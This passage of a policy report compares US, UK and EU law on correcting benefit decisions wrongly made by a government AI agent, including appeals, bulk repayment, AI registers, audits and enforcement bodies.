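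Few people used the new notices to challenge a termination. The Florida Agency for Health Care Administration's *Defendants' First Monthly Status Report* (2026) records 2,270 hearing requests in the 90 days people had to reply. By 31 July, officials had resolved 1,860 of them and held 42 hearings. They had also restored coverage for 18 people who were waiting for a hearing. The agency did not report how many people won.

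If the notices reached roughly 500,000 people, fewer than one in 200 asked for a hearing. Most of the rest may not have asked because they knew they no longer qualified. Others may have moved, found other insurance or given up. We cannot tell from the number of requests how many people were in each group, so it is poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

The 900 claimants in the hypothetical case look more like the people in Idaho than those in Florida, because one fault caused every cut and most of the claimants are still entitled to the benefit. The Florida court also mentioned *Febus v. Gallant*, an earlier case that is even closer to that of a faulty agent, in which a new computer program had produced wrong terminations "in a significant number of cases". However, if the office could not tell which of its decisions were wrong, a judge might prefer corrective notices.

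Since *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), federal courts have also generally been unable to order a state to pay benefits that it wrongly withheld in the past. For the 620 people already underpaid, a court could restore full payments from now on and make the state tell them how to claim the arrears, but they would have to get the arrears through the state's own procedures.

Even after people clearly win in court, the remedy may remain undecided. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Tennessee had violated the rights of people who lost Medicaid, in a case largely about a computerised eligibility system. In *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families reported that the judge had ordered mediation before deciding the remedy, and argued for restoring coverage retroactively.

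### What the White House memorandum adds

Under M-25-21's practice on human review and appeals, OMB lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process but tells them to avoid burdening people unnecessarily.

This practice could help people who appeal. For instance, making a claimant resend a payslip the agency already holds is an unnecessary burden. But the practice does not require the agency to keep paying during the appeal or to apply the result to anyone else. An agency that granted 40 appeals over the same misreading could leave the other 860 affected people underpaid and still comply.

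### Revising and quashing decisions in the United Kingdom

British officials have wide powers to correct benefit decisions without an appeal. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, the department can revise a decision on any ground if it starts within a month of notifying the claimant. In the hypothetical case, the office has until about 3 April to begin revising the 900 cuts and 150 debts without having to prove what kind of error occurred.

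After that, it needs a specific ground. The most useful is "official error", which has no time limit. The regulations define this as an error by an official to which nobody outside the department materially contributed. This definition does not clearly cover errors by an AI agent. If a supplier's payslip reader caused the mistake, the department could argue that an outsider had contributed to it. A claimant could answer that the department chose the supplier and that an official was responsible for the computer. The claimant has the better argument, but starting within the month avoids the dispute.

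Under the regulations, the department "may" use the official-error rule but does not have to. Claimants who want to force a change must first ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the decision. They generally live on the reduced amount in the meantime.

People use judicial review to challenge how a public body acts, such as its refusal to reopen files it knows are wrong. In England and Wales, claimants must apply promptly, and within three months. The court usually expects them to have used an ordinary appeal first if one was available. If they win, the court can make a quashing order, which removes the decision's legal effect.

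The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 gave these courts two ways to soften a quashing order:

- In a delayed order, the decision stays in force until a set date. A court might give the office until 30 April to make 900 new decisions, which would avoid a gap in which nobody knew what to pay.
- In a prospective order, the court removes or limits the effect on the past. If it did this to the 900 cuts, they would count as valid up to the date of the order, and the 620 people could not use the ruling to recover their money.

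Before using either, the court must consider the people who would benefit from an ordinary quashing order and any detriment to good administration. A court seems to have little reason to let underpayments stand when the office could use its own records to repay them. A prospective order makes more sense when thousands of people have arranged their affairs around an unlawful rule.

### Automated decisions under the UK's new data law

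The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's section on automated decisions has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Before then, organisations could fully automate significant decisions about people only in a few situations. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains that they now generally may do so if they add safeguards, but that the stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* describes the new rules as more flexible.

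The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them put their side
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

The payment agent's cuts qualify because nobody approved them. The office would have to give all 900 people information, whether or not they complained. This would help only if the information were specific enough to reveal the mistake. Telling people "we have counted 1,300 a week" would be much more useful than telling them "your income has changed".

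The other safeguards depend on the claimant acting. None of the four requires the office to keep paying the old amount or to check whether the same fault affected other people. A disability benefit would fall under the stricter limits because the decision uses health data, so the office would need either explicit consent or a law that permits such decisions in the public interest.

### Automated decisions and explanations in the European Union

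Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This amounts to a prohibition, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that authorise the decision and include suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law before its AI agent could cut payments by itself.

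A supplier or office might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on each case. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

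If caseworkers approved nearly every cut that an agent recommended, a claimant could cite the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the recommendation was the decision. The office could answer that the ruling dealt with two separate companies, while its caseworkers could see the payslips. The argument would then depend on whether the caseworkers looked at them. The ruling does not bind British courts, which will have to decide what counts as "meaningful" human involvement.

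The Court of Justice has also ruled on what an explanation must contain. The February 2025 case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how the company had used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. For one of the 900 claimants, such an explanation could be a single sentence: "If your income were 1,300 a month, your payment would not fall."

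The AI Act adds two rights for people affected by high-risk systems. These rights will apply to new benefits agents from December 2027. Under Article 26, the deployer must tell people that it is using such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires the deployer to change a decision or pay anyone.

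The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the right to be heard before an adverse decision, to see one's file and to receive reasons. As written, it binds only the EU's own institutions, although the Court of Justice applies similar principles to national authorities when they carry out EU law. Most benefits come from national law, so a claimant would usually depend on the equivalent national rules.

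Some of those national rules are stronger than anything in the GDPR or the AI Act. Under German social law, an authority must withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone benefits, even after the deadline for challenging it has passed. It must also pay arrears, usually for up to four years, or one year for basic income support.

### Who must repay people who never complained?

SNAP, the American food assistance program, has a rule much like Germany's. When a state agency finds that a household lost benefits through the agency's own error, it must restore them without being asked. It need not restore benefits lost more than 12 months before it discovered the loss. Medicaid's rule on corrective payments is narrower. It applies when someone wins a hearing or the agency decides in their favor before one.

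| | Must the body correct an error it knows about? | Must it look for others affected? | How far back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SNAP | Yes, without a request | No general duty | 12 months before discovery |
| US, Medicaid | Yes, for people who request a hearing and win | No | To the date of the wrong action |
| US, M-25-21 | No | No | Not covered |
| UK, Universal Credit | It may | No general duty | No limit for official error |
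| EU, GDPR and AI Act | Yes for the data, but not the payment | No | Not covered |
| Germany, social benefits | Yes | Not expressly | Usually four years |

The outcome for the 900 people therefore depends more on which benefit they receive than on whether an AI agent was involved. None of these rules clearly obliges an office to search old files for unknown errors, so an office that suspects a fault can put off searching for some time without breaking the law.

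Once staff have produced the list of 1,200 records, however, an office can no longer plead ignorance. A German office, or a state agency running SNAP, would have to pay. A British office could still argue that the word "may" gives it discretion, but refusing to correct hundreds of errors already on a list would be hard to defend as rational in a judicial review.

Governments have sometimes repaid people on this scale without individual appeals. From 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions searched its records for people with underpaid state pensions and found more than 100,000, many of them women who did not know they were owed money. Australia also refunded Robodebts without requiring each person to appeal.

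### The 900 cuts: appeals or correction by the office

If the office fixed the agent but left all 900 people to appeal, and one in five did so and won, 180 would get their money and 720 would not. With an average cut of 80 per payday, the office would keep underpaying those 720 people by a total of 57,600 every payday. At the Florida rate, only about four of the 900 would ask for a hearing, though more probably would here because far more of them are entitled to the money.

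The people who appeal are also unrepresentative of those affected. They are more likely to have kept their payslips, to read official letters easily and to have time to wait on the phone. Someone with one of the 150 false debts might pay it to avoid trouble.

It also takes less work in this case for the office to correct the records itself, because one program can correct most of them. In an appeal, the claimant would have to prove a fact already in the office's files.

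Individual appeals work better where the facts are personal. A caseworker cannot tell from a payslip that a claimant lost her job on 9 March, or that the short payment led to a late fee on her rent. So the office should first correct everyone's decision, then send each person the new one with its own right of appeal, because the recalculation could also be wrong. The Florida order is a good model for the decision letter because it requires enough detail for people to check the decision.

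### Objections to automatic repair

**Finality.** If governments had to reopen old decisions whenever someone found a mistake, people could not rely on those decisions and governments could never close their budgets. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a case about a Dutch poultry exporter, and held that EU law does not generally require authorities to reopen final decisions. One of the conditions for an exception was that the company had complained as soon as it learned of the error.

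But finality mainly protects people who have relied on a decision, and people do not rely on being underpaid. German law reflects this difference by making it much harder to withdraw a decision that favoured a claimant than one that wrongly denied them money. A limit on arrears, such as the 12 months in SNAP, addresses budget concerns more fairly than paying only those who complained.

Finality rules can also let a government avoid paying money it plainly owes. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found that it had underpaid tens of thousands of people moving onto a sickness benefit, it at first refused to pay arrears from before October 2014, when a tribunal had ruled on the issue. It relented in 2018 after a charity, the Child Poverty Action Group, took it to court.

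One objection to reviewing past decisions is that it takes staff away from new claims, and people waiting for a first payment may need help more urgently than people owed a small top-up. This objection is serious when the evidence is scattered or gone. The Dutch government had to choose between years of individual assessment and a flat payment that gave some parents more than they had lost.

In Florida, the court accepted that the costs were significant but held that they did not outweigh the harm. It also made the order cheaper to follow by letting the notices link to a table of income limits, because the state's system had not saved the limits it applied. For the payment agent, most of the cost depends on the quality of the log. Poor records should not excuse an office from repaying people, although they may justify a rougher method.

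Correcting decisions in bulk can lead an office to pay people who are owed nothing, which is why the Florida court refused to reinstate 500,000 people. People paid by mistake may also suffer if the office later asks for the money back.

The office can reduce this risk by recalculating each award and correcting only the cases with the same fault. If it cannot tell from the evidence which decisions were wrong, corrective notices are a reasonable second best, but they will miss many people.

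The same fault could also have led to overpayments. If the agent had read 60 weekly payslips as monthly, it would have underestimated those claimants' income and paid them too much. The UK can recover a Universal Credit overpayment even if the department caused it, although it can choose not to. German law often protects people who spent the money in good faith. The US Social Security Administration must waive recovery from someone who was not at fault if taking the money back would be unfair or defeat the purpose of the benefit.

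An office that repays 620 underpaid people and bills another 60 for overpayments in the same week would be acting consistently, but it would be charging those 60 people for its own mistake. It could instead correct their payments from the next payday and write off what it has already overpaid, which would cost little and avoid another 60 disputed decisions.

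## Who checks the government and what follows a breach

If a benefits office unlawfully leaves the 900 claimants underpaid, another part of the same state usually has to make it correct the payments. If a regulator fines the office, public money moves from one government account to another. Ministers may also control their inspectors' budgets, and they can ask the legislature to change a rule that their own departments have broken.

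The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Taxpayers funded both fines, and the money went back to the treasury. The two fines totalled less than 0.4 per cent of the €1.7 billion that the government has since paid to parents. It made those payments mostly because of pressure from families, journalists and members of parliament, who could apply it only once they knew what had happened.

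### What the public registers contain

The United States has the most detailed register of government AI. In 2022, Congress made it a legal requirement for five years that most federal agencies list their AI uses annually. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 edition, including 1,040 in operation and 314 retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the register does not cover state benefits offices.

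OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that an agency may have to complete. None covers incidents, suspensions or rollbacks. The closest are the "retired" status and a question about whether a high-impact use has an appropriate fail-safe. An agency could truthfully answer yes to that question without reporting that it had needed the fail-safe.

Suppose a federal agency ran the payment agent, suspended it on 12 March and restarted it in May. The agency would list the agent as deployed in two consecutive annual inventories. If the agency abandoned the agent instead, it would list the agent once as retired, with no field for the reason, and could then drop it from the inventory. The letter agent might never have its own entry, because OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses, such as drafting documents, as a group.

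OMB does not allow agencies to withhold an entry to hide an administrative error or avoid embarrassment. This is a good rule, but it has little effect on errors that no field covers.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Central departments must publish a record for each tool in scope, while councils can choose whether to publish. Each record describes the tool's purpose and data, the human role in decisions, how people can appeal, and the main risks. It also gives the tool's phase, which can be "retired", but the template has no field for incidents or rollbacks.

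In the EU, providers will have to register most high-risk systems in a database run by the European Commission, and public bodies will have to register their use of them. A public body must not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered. The public body's entry will include summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments, which neither of the other registers requires. Most of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will not.

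| | US inventory | UK standard | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute and OMB guidance | Government policy | Statute |
| Latest count | 3,611 uses in the 2025 edition | 33 records in January 2025 | No benefits office has to register until the high-risk rules start |
| Incidents | No field | No field | No field; serious incident reports go to authorities |
| Suspensions | Only permanent retirement | Only a change of phase | Only if the provider withdraws or recalls the system |
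| Rollbacks | No field | No field | No field |

A claimant could therefore use all three registers to learn that an agent exists, but not that it wrongly cut 900 payments.

### How many US uses met the April 2026 deadline?

Agencies designated 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. By 3 April 2026, they had to apply the minimum practices to those in operation or stop using them. The inventory does not give a reliable count of how many complied.

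Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This does not prove that the safeguards themselves were absent. Agencies first published these inventories in January, and several updated theirs around the deadline.

AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 uses had an established appeal process. This figure may make agencies look worse than they are, because many of the uses were not yet in operation and OMB did not require answers for those. Agencies gave no answer for 317 uses and marked appeals as not applicable for another 34. Of the remaining 94, 16 had an appeal process and 78 were still working on one. That is still a poor result, because someone whose benefit has been cut by an AI system needs an appeal process that already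 exists.

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, a FedScoop survey of 28 agencies, gives a better picture of the deadline itself. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports these results, among others:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
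| Labor | Reported full compliance; one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

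Justice and Homeland Security, which published nothing, account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38 per cent. But the deadline did lead some agencies to stop some uses of AI. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, as OMB had ordered.

Few agencies seem to have needed a waiver. The Department of Energy had one of the few in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not had an independent review. Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the practices should not have applied to it. Biometric Update reported that the earlier memorandum, M-24-10, let agencies request extensions. M-25-21 has no such procedure but offers waivers and the exemption for pilots.

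Relabelling a use is easier than obtaining a waiver. Agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agencies decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the riskier category and eight into it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

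Some of those decisions may be right. The relabelled uses at Energy included Microsoft's general office assistant, which may well have little effect on anyone's rights. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and she thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover far more systems, including an agent whose recommendations caseworkers nearly always approve.

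### What auditors found when they checked

Agencies write their own inventory entries. Auditors who looked behind them found problems that the inventories did not reveal.

The clearest evidence comes from *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, an auditor who works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to its head. The report examined 82 operational AI uses from the department's 2024 inventory. Seventy-three had started without an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to run. Two of the other nine lacked required documents.

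The auditors also picked eight uses that seemed potentially high-impact. Officials had not done or documented the required review of whether they were. The department missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. The auditors could not confirm that its inventory was complete because the inventory relied entirely on staff reporting their own projects.

USDA OIG made four recommendations about policies and procedures, none of which involved switching anything off, and the department accepted them all. A department that has not worked out which of its AI uses are high-impact can easily avoid OMB's requirement to discontinue them.

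The Treasury's tax inspector general reviewed five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found that four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting how. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the IRS, but an undocumented test is of little use to a taxpayer who wants to challenge the result.

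The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits agencies for Congress, separately found that the IRS inventory was incomplete. The missing entries included tools that officials said they had contracted to help build criminal cases, which a person facing prosecution might have particular reason to know about. GAO also reported that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools.

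The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

An agency can also complete its paperwork and still have staff who cannot deal with a fault. Veterans Affairs gave the fullest answers of any large user of high-impact AI. But FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the inspector general's preliminary review found the department's health service had no formal way to "identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. An agency without such a system could not reliably fill in an incident field even if OMB added one.

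### Whether British departments publish their records

Ministers announced in February 2024 that the UK's transparency standard would become mandatory for departments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in March 2025 that there were 33 records as of that January. For comparison, 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered a 2023 National Audit Office survey said they had already deployed AI.

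These figures do not give a compliance rate. The standard excludes some AI tools and covers algorithms that are not AI. Calculating a rate would require a list of every tool that should have a record. The US inventory has the same weakness, but American inspectors can compare it with what they find inside an agency.

People outside government have sometimes learned more from freedom of information requests. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used one to obtain an internal analysis of a machine-learning system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in Universal Credit advances. The charity had to know enough about the system to ask for the analysis, which had found statistically significant differences in how the system treated claimants of different ages, nationalities and other characteristics.

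### Enforcement in the United States

M-25-21 gives claimants no right to sue, so anyone who goes to court has to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to notice and a hearing.

That leaves officials to enforce the memorandum. OMB can ask an agency for evidence that it follows the practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can overrule a colleague who classed a use as low-impact. OMB and the chief AI officers are also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. Rules and committees are already plentiful, as GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight or advisory groups as of July 2025.

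Inspectors general have wide access to their agencies' records, but they can only recommend changes. They are also open to political pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Even so, all three offices have criticised their agencies' handling of AI since the dismissals.

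GAO is independent of the President and has a legal right to agencies' records, but in practice it depends heavily on their cooperation. It can go to court for records but rarely does. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage when GAO audited how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled data. GAO could not establish whether the public's data had been protected.

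Congress has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, cut an agency's budget or turn the memorandum into law. Whether it uses them in response to a faulty benefits agent depends on whether enough members care about the problem and whether their party controls a committee.

### Enforcement in the United Kingdom

The UK's data protection regulator can demand information, inspect a public body and order it to stop using personal data in a particular way. It can also impose fines, but since 2022 it has mostly reserved these for the worst public sector cases. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing the details of its whole workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy. The regulator argues that a large fine takes money from public services and can hurt the same people as the breach.

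An order to stop the payment agent would help claimants more than a fine would. The regulator could give such an order only for a breach of data protection law, so it would have to base its case on the false incomes or the missing safeguards for automated decisions, not on benefits law.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments, usually after a member of Parliament refers them. The ombudsman can recommend an apology and compensation but cannot order either. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended payments to women who had received late notice that their pension age was rising. Ministers admitted maladministration and apologised, but that December they refused to pay.

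The National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents. It showed how HMRC's Child Benefit checks had gone wrong, though it had no power to restore anyone's payment. The Public Accounts Committee can question senior officials in public about the audit office's findings, and the government has to reply. Courts can issue binding orders, but only if someone brings a case in time.

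### Enforcement in the European Union

The AI Act gives outsiders a more direct route, because Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code. It can also order an organisation to correct or withdraw a system. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents the Act requires and ask for a technical test if those are not enough.

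The Act does not entitle a complainant to a decision on her own case. The authority must take complaints into account when it plans its work, but it could use her complaint as evidence without ever telling her whether the agent had broken the law. The GDPR gives complainants stronger protection because they can go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with their complaints.

For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Act as adopted in 2024 does not include Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments, in the list of duties this maximum covers. Countries therefore have to set their own penalties for a benefits office that skips the assessment.

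Each member state also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. Countries already have the same choice under the GDPR, and they have made it differently:

- Germany's federal data protection law rules out fines against public authorities.
- Ireland caps them at €1 million for public bodies that do not compete with private companies.
- The Netherlands allows full fines, as its tax authority found out.

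These choices concern data protection, and a country may decide differently for AI. If Germany made the same choice for AI, its benefits offices would still have to obey orders to correct or withdraw a system.

An Irish case suggests that orders to correct or stop a practice matter more than the size of the fine. In June 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 for unlawfully using facial recognition to register people for a public services card. It also gave the department nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop. The fine was small for a government department, but the order affected how it could treat everyone who applied for a card.

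The European Commission can also take an EU government to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the AI Act, for instance by not giving its regulator enough powers. The court can eventually impose financial penalties. These cases take years and address a country's general failings, so they would not help with one office's wrong payments.

| | What outsiders can see | What they can demand | What they can obtain |
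|---|---|---|---|
| US | Annual inventory, waiver summaries, published audits | Agency records under freedom of information law | Court orders under other law, but none for breaking M-25-21 |
| UK | Transparency records, published audits | Official documents; their own data; an ombudsman's investigation through an MP | Orders from the data regulator or a court; recommendations from the ombudsman |
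| EU, once the high-risk rules apply | Public entries in the database | Their own data; an explanation of the decision; a complaint to an authority | Orders to correct or withdraw a system; fines if national law allows them |

### Internal rules or statutory duties?

Supporters of flexible internal rules can point out that agencies use AI for very different things. A tool that reads breast scans and one that processes benefit claims can hurt people in different ways, and the staff who run each service know its risks best. A government can also revise a memorandum quickly. OMB replaced its 2024 rules after about a year, while the EU had to pass amending legislation just to change the dates in its AI Act. Internal rules can work without a court case, as when Veterans Affairs withdrew four AI uses around the deadline.

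Clara Langevin accepts the need for flexibility about risks but not about procedures. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares how agencies planned to handle waivers. At the General Services Administration (GSA), waiver requests go to the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, was still developing its procedure. People on probation have at least as much to lose from a faulty system as the people GSA serves, but the agency has fewer staff to prevent one.

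The April deadline is further evidence against relying on internal rules alone. Agencies faced no fixed penalty for missing it, and each agency decided which of its own AI uses it covered. A statute can take that decision away from the agency, give claimants a right to sue, and stay in force after a change of government.

However, American agencies have neglected statutory duties too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, a year after Congress wrote the inventory into law. Legislators can also delay a statute when the deadline becomes inconvenient, as the EU did. A legal duty is most useful when someone outside the agency can check the facts and order a correction. The inventory law gives the public a list but no way to make an agency fix a wrong entry.

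A rigid statute could also make services worse. If every change to a low-risk agent needed a regulator's approval, an office might put off fixing a payslip reader it knew was faulty. This is a reason to keep technical details out of legislation, but a much weaker argument against a short legal duty to report serious errors and correct the decisions they caused.

### Bills that would change the position

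In the United States, the PREPARED for AI Act would have written risk classification and testing of federal AI into law. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will also lapse.

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill in September 2024 on automated decisions by public authorities. It would have made impact assessments and transparency records legal duties, required systems to keep logs, and set up an independent service to resolve disputes. The bill did not become law, and private members' bills rarely do without government support.

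As introduced in September 2025, the British government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would place public bodies and officials under a duty of candour towards inquiries and investigations, and make it an offence to mislead the public seriously and improperly. The bill is not about AI, but such a duty would have been relevant to Robodebt, where officials withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman. It would be less useful against an honest error that no one had yet begun to investigate.

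The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a breach had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a claimant who wants the agent's logs for a damages claim still depends largely on national rules of evidence.
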